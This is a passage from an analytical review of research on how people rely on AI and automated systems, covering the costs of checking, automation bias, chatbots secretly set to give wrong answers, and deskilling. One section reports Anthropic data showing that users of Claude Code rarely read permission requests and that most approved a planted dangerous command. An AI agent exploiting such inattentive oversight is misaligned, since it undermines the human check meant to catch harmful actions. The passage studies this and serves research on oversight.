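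Their account long predates chatbots but extends to them fairly naturally. Fluency is a reasonable clue to knowledge in people, because someone who doesn't know a subject tends to hesitate or get the terms wrong. A language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one, so a reader who judges by fluency can't tell them apart. Confident wording has the same weakness unless the model uses it more often when it is right. If it does, trusting its confident answers more is good calibration.

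### The cost of checking

An alert operator who knows exactly how reliable her system is may still stop checking, because each check costs her something and most checks find nothing. The rough rule for when a check is worth making can be stated as a formula:

Check when error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Suppose an uncaught error costs the operator 500, a check costs 20, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, not checking costs her an average of 0.10 × 500 = 50 per case. Checking costs an average of 20 + (0.10 × 0.20 × 500) = 30, including the errors she still misses, so she should check.

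Now the supplier improves the system, and the error rate falls to 4 per cent. Not checking costs 0.04 × 500 = 20. Checking costs 20 + 0.04 × 0.20 × 500 = 24. She should stop checking, and every remaining error then gets through.

| System's error rate | Average cost without checking | Average cost with checking | Cheaper policy | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 30 | Check | 20 |
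| 6% | 30 | 26 | Check | 12 |
| 4% | 20 | 24 | Don't check | 40 |
| 2% | 10 | 22 | Don't check | 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 21 | Don't check | 10 |

Checking stops being worth its cost when the error rate falls below 5 per cent, because a check costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 400 when there is an error. If the error rate falls from 10 to 4 per cent and people stop checking, uncaught errors double from 20 to 40 per 1,000 cases. They return to 20 only when the error rate reaches 2 per cent.

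The operator is still better off, because her average cost has fallen from 30 to 20. She bears the whole loss herself in this example, so she isn't being careless at anyone else's expense. The calculation would be different if the loss fell on someone else. She also isn't over-relying on the system, because checking would cost more than it saved. An investigator who looked only at the 40 errors could easily conclude that she was negligent.

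The rule requires the operator to know the error rate, but she often won't, because the rate is hard to learn when errors are rare. It also treats all cases alike. If some are visibly riskier than others, she can apply the rule to each one and check only those where the error rate is above 5 per cent.

Attention affects whether checking is worthwhile because it changes the chance of catching an error. If fatigue cuts that chance from 80 to 40 per cent, a check prevents half as much loss, and the error rate above which checking is worthwhile doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. A tired operator therefore has less reason to check, as well as less ability to catch errors.

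Checking a system can also take more work than it seems to. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators were still making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. They might have done better with no assistance, or by letting the computer decide.

### When a better system weakens effort

An employer may want errors caught even when an employee doesn't think checking is worth her effort. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled this conflict in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, the employer gives the final say to either the employee or an AI, and the employee must put in effort to learn which option is best. A better AI makes that effort less likely to change the result, so she has less reason to make it. If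 the employer wants the effort, it may do better to give her the final say, or even to invest less in making the AI reliable.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, develops a related model and tests the idea on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate and can either rely on it or make the effort to find out the truth for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose the effort of investigating subtracts 0.2. If the signal leaves her 70 per cent sure, relying on it is worth 0.7 on average and investigating is worth 0.8, so she investigates and is always right. If a more precise AI leaves her 90 per cent sure, relying on it is worth 0.9, so she stops investigating and is wrong one time in ten.

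As the AI improves from useless to perfect, the combined accuracy of the recruiter and the AI therefore falls and then rises. This result depends on the generous assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that if effort were less effective, the curve would be J-shaped rather than U-shaped. Under the same assumption, recruiters in the model who underestimate the AI make better decisions, because their extra effort never leads to a mistake.

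For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he could score every decision against the test results.

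He assigned the recruiters randomly to four groups. One had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI's help, learning after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, for which they got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The times and the recruiters' accuracy in the table are approximate, because they are calculated by adding the estimated effect of each AI to the average for the group without one.

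| Group | AI alone correct | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 20 | 72% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Near-perfect AI | Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

The clearest result was that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI, while those with the stronger AI spent no longer than recruiters without it. The other measure of effort, how many times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ clearly between the two AI groups.

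The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The share of correct decisions was about one percentage point higher with the weaker AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The weaker AI may therefore have helped the recruiters' confidence match the facts better without making their decisions much more accurate.

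The accuracy figures also fit poorly with the title's image of people asleep at the wheel. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the stronger AI would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. The actual recruiters were right about 74 per cent of the time, so on balance they lost accuracy by overruling it. This is clearer in the group with the near-perfect AI, who rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations even though Dell'Acqua had told them it was almost never wrong. Recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained less from that AI than the others did. The experiment supports the claim that people spend less time on a task when they have a better system, but much of the accuracy they lost came from under-reliance.

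### Approvals by users of coding agents

Newer evidence comes from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, has traditionally asked for permission before each action, although users could turn the requests off. Each request is a chance for the user to check the action, and Anthropic has published figures on how users respond.

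Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports that new users let an AI agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Growing trust is one explanation for the increase. But Anthropic notes that the product required manual approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people who always wanted more independence and took a while to change the setting.

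The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some experienced users had apparently changed how they checked the agent. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one, but someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and stop it when it goes wrong. This takes less clicking, but Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of monitoring.

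By the summer, many users had cut back the permission requests they saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. When the agent did ask, users approved 97 per cent of requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. It published the figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

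An approval rate of 97 per cent can't by itself show whether users are checking requests. Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5 per cent. A reviewer who refused 30 harmless requests and approved all 5 dangerous ones would approve 97 per cent, and so look stricter. The rate also leaves out commands that users had already exempted from approval, and it doesn't distinguish a user who read a routine command and agreed with it from one who never looked.

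Anthropic compares the figure with how often users reject the agent's plan for a whole task, which is 39 per cent of the time. This shows that people don't approve everything, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully they read commands, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user can reject a safe plan because she wants the work done another way, but she seldom has a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder.

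Anthropic tested whether people read permission requests by planting one they ought to refuse. The 1,053 paid testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with the research on vigilance, but testers may also have learned that the requests in this study were nearly always harmless.

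The testers may have been less careful than programmers at work, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But if 13.6 per cent is roughly right for ordinary users, many of them have little reason to read requests under the checking rule. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cause a $500 loss, reading a request prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.136 × $500, or about 7 cents. That pays for about four seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. If the command could wipe out a database worth $500,000, the same reading is worth $68, but a user in the habit of clicking through is likely to approve that command too.

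## What people do when the system's advice is wrong

Only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command that the company had planted, though anyone who read it could see it was bad. But with a hard puzzle or an ambiguous X-ray, a person who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Measuring the harm that wrong advice does therefore requires a comparison group that gets no advice, which some of the best-known experiments lack.

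### Simulated flights and mammograms

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic experiment on the subject. Students kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching gauges for events that required a response. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was highly reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right.

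The aid gave no prompt during six of the events. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of these events, while students without it responded to 97 per cent, so having the aid led to many omission errors. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. This rate of commission errors is harder to interpret because the group without an aid received no false recommendations and so provides no comparison.

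In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
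|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. The most experienced group still misclassified more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, though their 45.5 per cent accuracy is a rough figure because the group had only five people. The comparison also includes no readings done without advice, only readings with right or wrong suggestions. It can't show how many of the errors the suggestions caused, because radiologists reading alone disagree about these categories too.

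### A chatbot that is secretly wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people who worked without AI. The study used seven puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10.

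In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a university laboratory. A randomly chosen 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People in this second group consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

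The table gives the share of puzzles that participants answered correctly in the first and third experiments. The figures for the chatbot include puzzles on which people could have consulted it but didn't.

| | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

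In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and a faulty one lowered it by about 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). Out of every 100 puzzles with a faulty chatbot, participants consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42, or 80 per cent of those 53. They still got only about 14 fewer right than people without AI. They would probably have got most of those 42 wrong anyway, because the chatbot made the mistake that people tend to make on these puzzles.

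On average, access to this chatbot improved accuracy. If it was right on half of the puzzles, people who had it got about 51 per cent correct, compared with 46 per cent for people who worked alone. Assuming the effects of right and wrong advice stayed the same size at other error rates, the chatbot would help on balance if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time.

The rise in confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for people without it, though their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not clearly less confident, which suggests that they mostly hadn't noticed the errors. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were as confident with a faulty chatbot as with a correct one.

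### Time pressure, money and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants relied on the chatbot no more than people with unlimited time did. They consulted it on 49.9 per cent of puzzles, compared with 53.9 per cent for people with unlimited time, and followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3 and 74.6 per cent). The timer mainly made everyone less accurate. On puzzles without AI, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

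Among people in a hurry, those who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when it was correct, much better than people with unlimited time and no AI. When it was wrong, they got 12.1 per cent right. However, these frequent users had chosen to consult it that often, and they trusted AI more than the other participants did.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether a reason to be careful would help. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The share of wrong chatbot answers that they rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent, against 87.6), so they had become better at telling when the chatbot was wrong, not just more suspicious of it.

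But reward and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without AI. Compared with working alone, using a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without reward and feedback (from 42.4 to 30.7) and by about 19 points in the group with them (from 64.2 to 45.5). The difference between these drops is fairly uncertain because the figures for working alone come from a single puzzle per person. The group with reward and feedback was more accurate in every condition, but it had more correct answers to lose and still followed over half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Everyone who got the money also got the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

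### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, for example by pasting in a question and copying out the answer. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when someone works out which sum to do and then uses a calculator.

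Shaw and Nave could not observe what participants were thinking, so they used the answers to distinguish surrender from offloading. They looked at cases in which a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the participant followed the chatbot, and as offloading if the participant rejected its answer and got the puzzle right. Across all the experiments, with 1,372 participants, 73.2 per cent of these cases were surrender and 19.7 per cent were offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer and gave another wrong one. Reward and feedback cut surrender to 57.9 per cent.

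This way of counting probably overstates surrender. A participant may first think that the ball costs 10 cents, then ask the chatbot and get the same answer. She is wrong and should have thought harder, but she has not replaced her judgement with the machine's. Participants gave no answer before they consulted the chatbot, so nobody can tell her apart from someone who never thought about the puzzle. The method also doesn't measure surrender on puzzles the chatbot got right, where surrendering and checking carefully lead to the same answer.

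There is some evidence that the people who followed wrong answers were thinking less. In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test had about a quarter the odds of following a faulty answer, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about three and a half times the odds. Shaw and Nave don't consider surrendering to the system irrational in itself, since deferring to a system that is better than you can be the best policy.

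### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had no separate option for this, but it is the main measure in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, a total of 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

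Marcoccia and colleagues chose both the questions and the AI model so that the advice would be wrong. Following good advice is usually sensible, and they wanted to study deference that did not improve people's answers. The questions asked about details that seldom appear in the text that language models learn from, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads people.

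| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: as 1b, larger sample | 32% | 2% |
| 4: advice appears automatically | 35% | 1% |

These figures are for participants with no money at stake. The drop from 44 to 3 per cent in experiment 1b is the largest of the five. The rate at which people without AI declined varied a lot and was lowest in the second experiment, possibly because asking people how confident they were in each answer encouraged them to guess. With AI, hardly anyone declined in any version.

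Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the pooled results of the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people without AI were correct 27.5 per cent of the time and people with AI 9.2 per cent. Wrong advice must therefore have replaced many answers that people would have got right. People with AI were also more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

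Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the effect to "merely having access" to AI. That description fits the design, but when nothing was at stake, participants asked for the advice on about nine questions out of ten. The effect may therefore come from seeing a plausible answer rather than from knowing that one is available. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in some search engines, and the result was similar.

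### What a wrong answer cost

Three of the five experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under these rules, answering earns money on average only if a person is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

In the third experiment, which reminded participants of the rules at every question, the money raised the share of questions that people declined from 2 to 8 per cent among those with AI and from 32 to 41 per cent among those without it. It also led people to ask for advice less often (from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six) and raised the accuracy of those who had AI from 11 to 16 per cent. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

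These percentages imply that AI cost the participants money. With payment at stake, people without AI got 27 per cent right, declined 41 per cent and so got about 32 per cent wrong, losing an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI got about 76 per cent wrong and lost about 36 cents, when they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

The participants may still have taken the incentive into account. In the second experiment, people who had AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. Someone who believes she has a 73 per cent chance of being right should answer. Her mistake is overestimating that chance, and she could hardly have known that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Chatbots answer most factual questions correctly, so trusting one about a film may be a reasonable policy, even though it works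 badly on questions chosen this way.

Marcoccia and colleagues reject the idea that participants were sensibly delegating, since the advice was bad. That argument confuses how good the advice was with how good it looked. Their stronger evidence is that a modest payment made people ask for less advice and answer more accurately, although the advice was the same. At least some participants therefore had doubts, or knowledge of their own, that they didn't use when no money was at stake. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, it is still untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when a chatbot is usually right.

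### Doctors with flawed advice

Film trivia and puzzles don't represent professional work well. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for one group, and added no errors for the other.

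Doctors who received the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The advice was wrong in only half of the cases, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

Some of that gap would exist even if every doctor had ignored the flawed advice, because the other group benefited from correct advice on the same cases. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the gap between a correct and a faulty chatbot was 39.5 points, but only 14.3 of those were harm relative to working alone. The rest was the benefit of correct advice. The trial had no group of unaided doctors, so its gap can't be divided this way. It does show that a chatbot's mistakes can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training.

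### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found that people rely too little on a system after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Some had first watched the model make forecasts and seen that they were often wrong. They were less likely to choose the model than people who had not watched it, even when they had also seen that it was more accurate than the human, and this cost them money.

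Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. The advice was the same number for everyone, but some participants thought it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and her colleagues measured how far each person moved:

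Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, is then advised 80 and settles on 74 has moved 40% of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. In one experiment, lay participants gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.45 and other people's advice 0.30, so they favoured the algorithm but still moved less than halfway towards it. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

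Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than their names suggest, because the experiments behind them differed. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes and had to rely entirely on either the model or a human. Logg's participants mostly knew nothing about the algorithm's record and could move their estimates part of the way toward its advice. The studies also compared the algorithm with different alternatives, and people may prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's but still prefer their own to both. Logg and her colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate.

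Seeing a system make errors does not always make people less willing to follow its advice, however. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who got feedback could see which of the chatbot's answers had misled them, but afterwards they followed its correct answers at least as often as participants who got no feedback. This may be because they could reason about each puzzle and see where the chatbot had gone wrong. Someone forecasting a student's success has little basis for deciding which of a model's forecasts to doubt, so she may reject the model altogether.

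### Child-welfare workers and civil servants

The best evidence from outside the laboratory that people can catch a system's mistakes comes from the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports the county should investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the system to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructed the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

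The staff used the scores, since their decisions changed after the county introduced the tool. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information that participants in most experiments lack, including what the caller had said and the family's records, and they had made such decisions before the tool arrived. A badly wrong score would often have conflicted with what they already knew. The study covers one office and was not a randomised experiment, but it examined real errors in decisions that had consequences for families.

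Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in government decisions in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. This is a narrower test than the others, since people may follow bad advice from both equally, which the comparison would not detect.

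They also tested for "selective adherence", following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. They found it in the second experiment, to a similar degree for the algorithm and the human expert, but not in the third, the only one with civil servants as participants. The third experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. That is plausible, but they had no group of civil servants from before the scandal to compare with.

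### Financial advice: what people prefer and what moves them

Distrust of AI may not protect people from its errors. *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, from the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс, summarises a study of investment decisions by researchers at City St George's, University of London. More than 1,250 people said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment decision with real money at risk, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise their decision. Most participants disliked AI and preferred a human adviser, but AI and human advice influenced their decisions equally.

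In earlier work at the same university, Musso and Kappes (2023) had 138 people play a similar investment game for 32 rounds in one study and 578 people play for 26 rounds in another. Playing repeatedly let people learn how good their adviser was, whereas many experiments on advice measure only a first reaction.

The City St George's result suggests that surveys of whom people would rather consult do little to predict whose advice would change their decisions. Stated preferences probably matter more outside the laboratory, where people choose their own adviser and can avoid AI if they dislike it.

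The advice in some of these experiments may have been good, in which case following it was no mistake. An experiment at the University of Bayreuth made clear which advice was wrong by offering people two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, 2026). According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), about 3,700 people took part, and the share who chose the better fund fell from 64 to 34 per cent when a chatbot was told to promote the worse one. That share rose by more than 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better fund.

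The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that the chatbot's influence was not measurably weaker among participants who learned that it belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

That last result is at odds with the one from City St George's, where human and AI advice had equal influence. Such experiments can vary who gives the advice, what it says, or both. The Bayreuth chatbot may have been more persuasive because it argued better than the human advisers, regardless of how people feel about AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with customers of a large German savings bank, came closer to isolating the effect of who gives the advice. Some customers received advice from an AI alone, and others received advice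 that a human adviser had produced with an AI. Human involvement made the advice more persuasive, according to HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025). It may have mattered more here because the customers were deciding about their own investments.

### Whether people and AI do better together

With results this varied, it helps to look at many experiments at once. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and her colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could combine results from different tasks.

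People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 100 invented cases used earlier to explain the reliance rates show the same pattern.

The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where the person was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. A likely reason is that a person who is good at a task can also recognise wrong advice about it, as the Pennsylvania hotline staff apparently did. A person who is worse than the AI needs its advice more but is less able to judge it.

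People also lose accuracy by overruling the AI when it is right, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, so doing worse than the AI alone does not show over-reliance. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most research on chatbots, and most involved choosing from a fixed set of answers. Results looked better for tasks in which people create something, such as a text, but far fewer came from such tasks.

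### Laboratory error rates and ordinary use

These figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in daily life, because the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. It was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, half of the doctors' cases, about half of the puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. If a chatbot is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a person follows 80 per cent of its errors, she will follow 4 wrong answers in every 100. She would have made some of those mistakes without the chatbot.

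The 80 per cent figure used in that calculation may not hold outside the experiment. People who have seen a system be right hundreds of times check it less, so they may follow more than 80 per cent of its rare errors. On the other hand, someone deciding about her own health or savings has more reason to check than a participant earning 20 cents a puzzle. She can also get outside help, which Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use.

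The kind of error also matters. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the most tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, and Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that few people remember, so people were unlikely to notice either kind of error. An error is much easier to notice when a navigation app directs a driver towards a barricade. Ordinary errors fall somewhere in this range, and no experiment described here used a representative sample of the questions people ask and the errors chatbots make.

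Data on ordinary use can show whether people end up better or worse off overall. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) linked what American investors asked an AI assistant to their trades and portfolios, on a wealth-management platform that introduced the assistant in November 2024. After adopting it, investors shifted from individual shares towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return they lost through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those whose portfolios had been least diversified.

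The Bayreuth chatbot made investors' choices much worse because the researchers had instructed it to, while the assistant Baldinger studied seems to have given mostly sound advice. People may have deferred to both equally readily. Baldinger's investors had chosen to use the platform, and she compared people who adopted the assistant at different times rather than assigning it at random, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. Even with an average gain, some investors may have followed advice that was wrong for them.

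## What long dependence does to skill

An investor who follows an AI assistant's sound advice may end up with a better portfolio without getting any better at choosing one. This does her no harm while the assistant works and stays available. But if it fails, or if she has to judge whether its advice is sound, she needs that skill herself.

Long dependence on an automated system can erode a skill a user once had, or keep her from learning it because the system does the work that would have taught her. It can also leave the skill intact but give her too little time to use it when the system suddenly stops. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, use "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill and "upskilling inhibition" for the failure to acquire one. The 22 papers in their systematic review were almost all interview studies, reviews, conceptual articles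 and opinion pieces, so there was much more worry about deskilling in medicine than measurement of it.

### Losing a skill: colonoscopy in Poland

People lose skills they don't practise. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew it less accurately.

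The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly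 28 years' experience.

The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Taken at face value, the drop means that the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

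The AI may not be to blame, however, because other relevant conditions changed between the autumn and the winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

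Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. A comparison with centres that never introduced AI would have been useful. If their detection rates had also fallen by six points that winter, the AI would explain none of the drop.

Some of the study's other figures also suggest that loss of skill does not explain the whole drop. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found on their own in the autumn. In randomised trials, such tools raised detection by about eight percentage points, so either the AI was making up for only part of a large loss of skill, or the winter patients had fewer adenomas. The drop was also much larger among the five women doctors, whose rate fell from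 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good spell gives way to an ordinary one.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. A doctor who is paying less attention can presumably recover faster than one who has forgotten what to look for.

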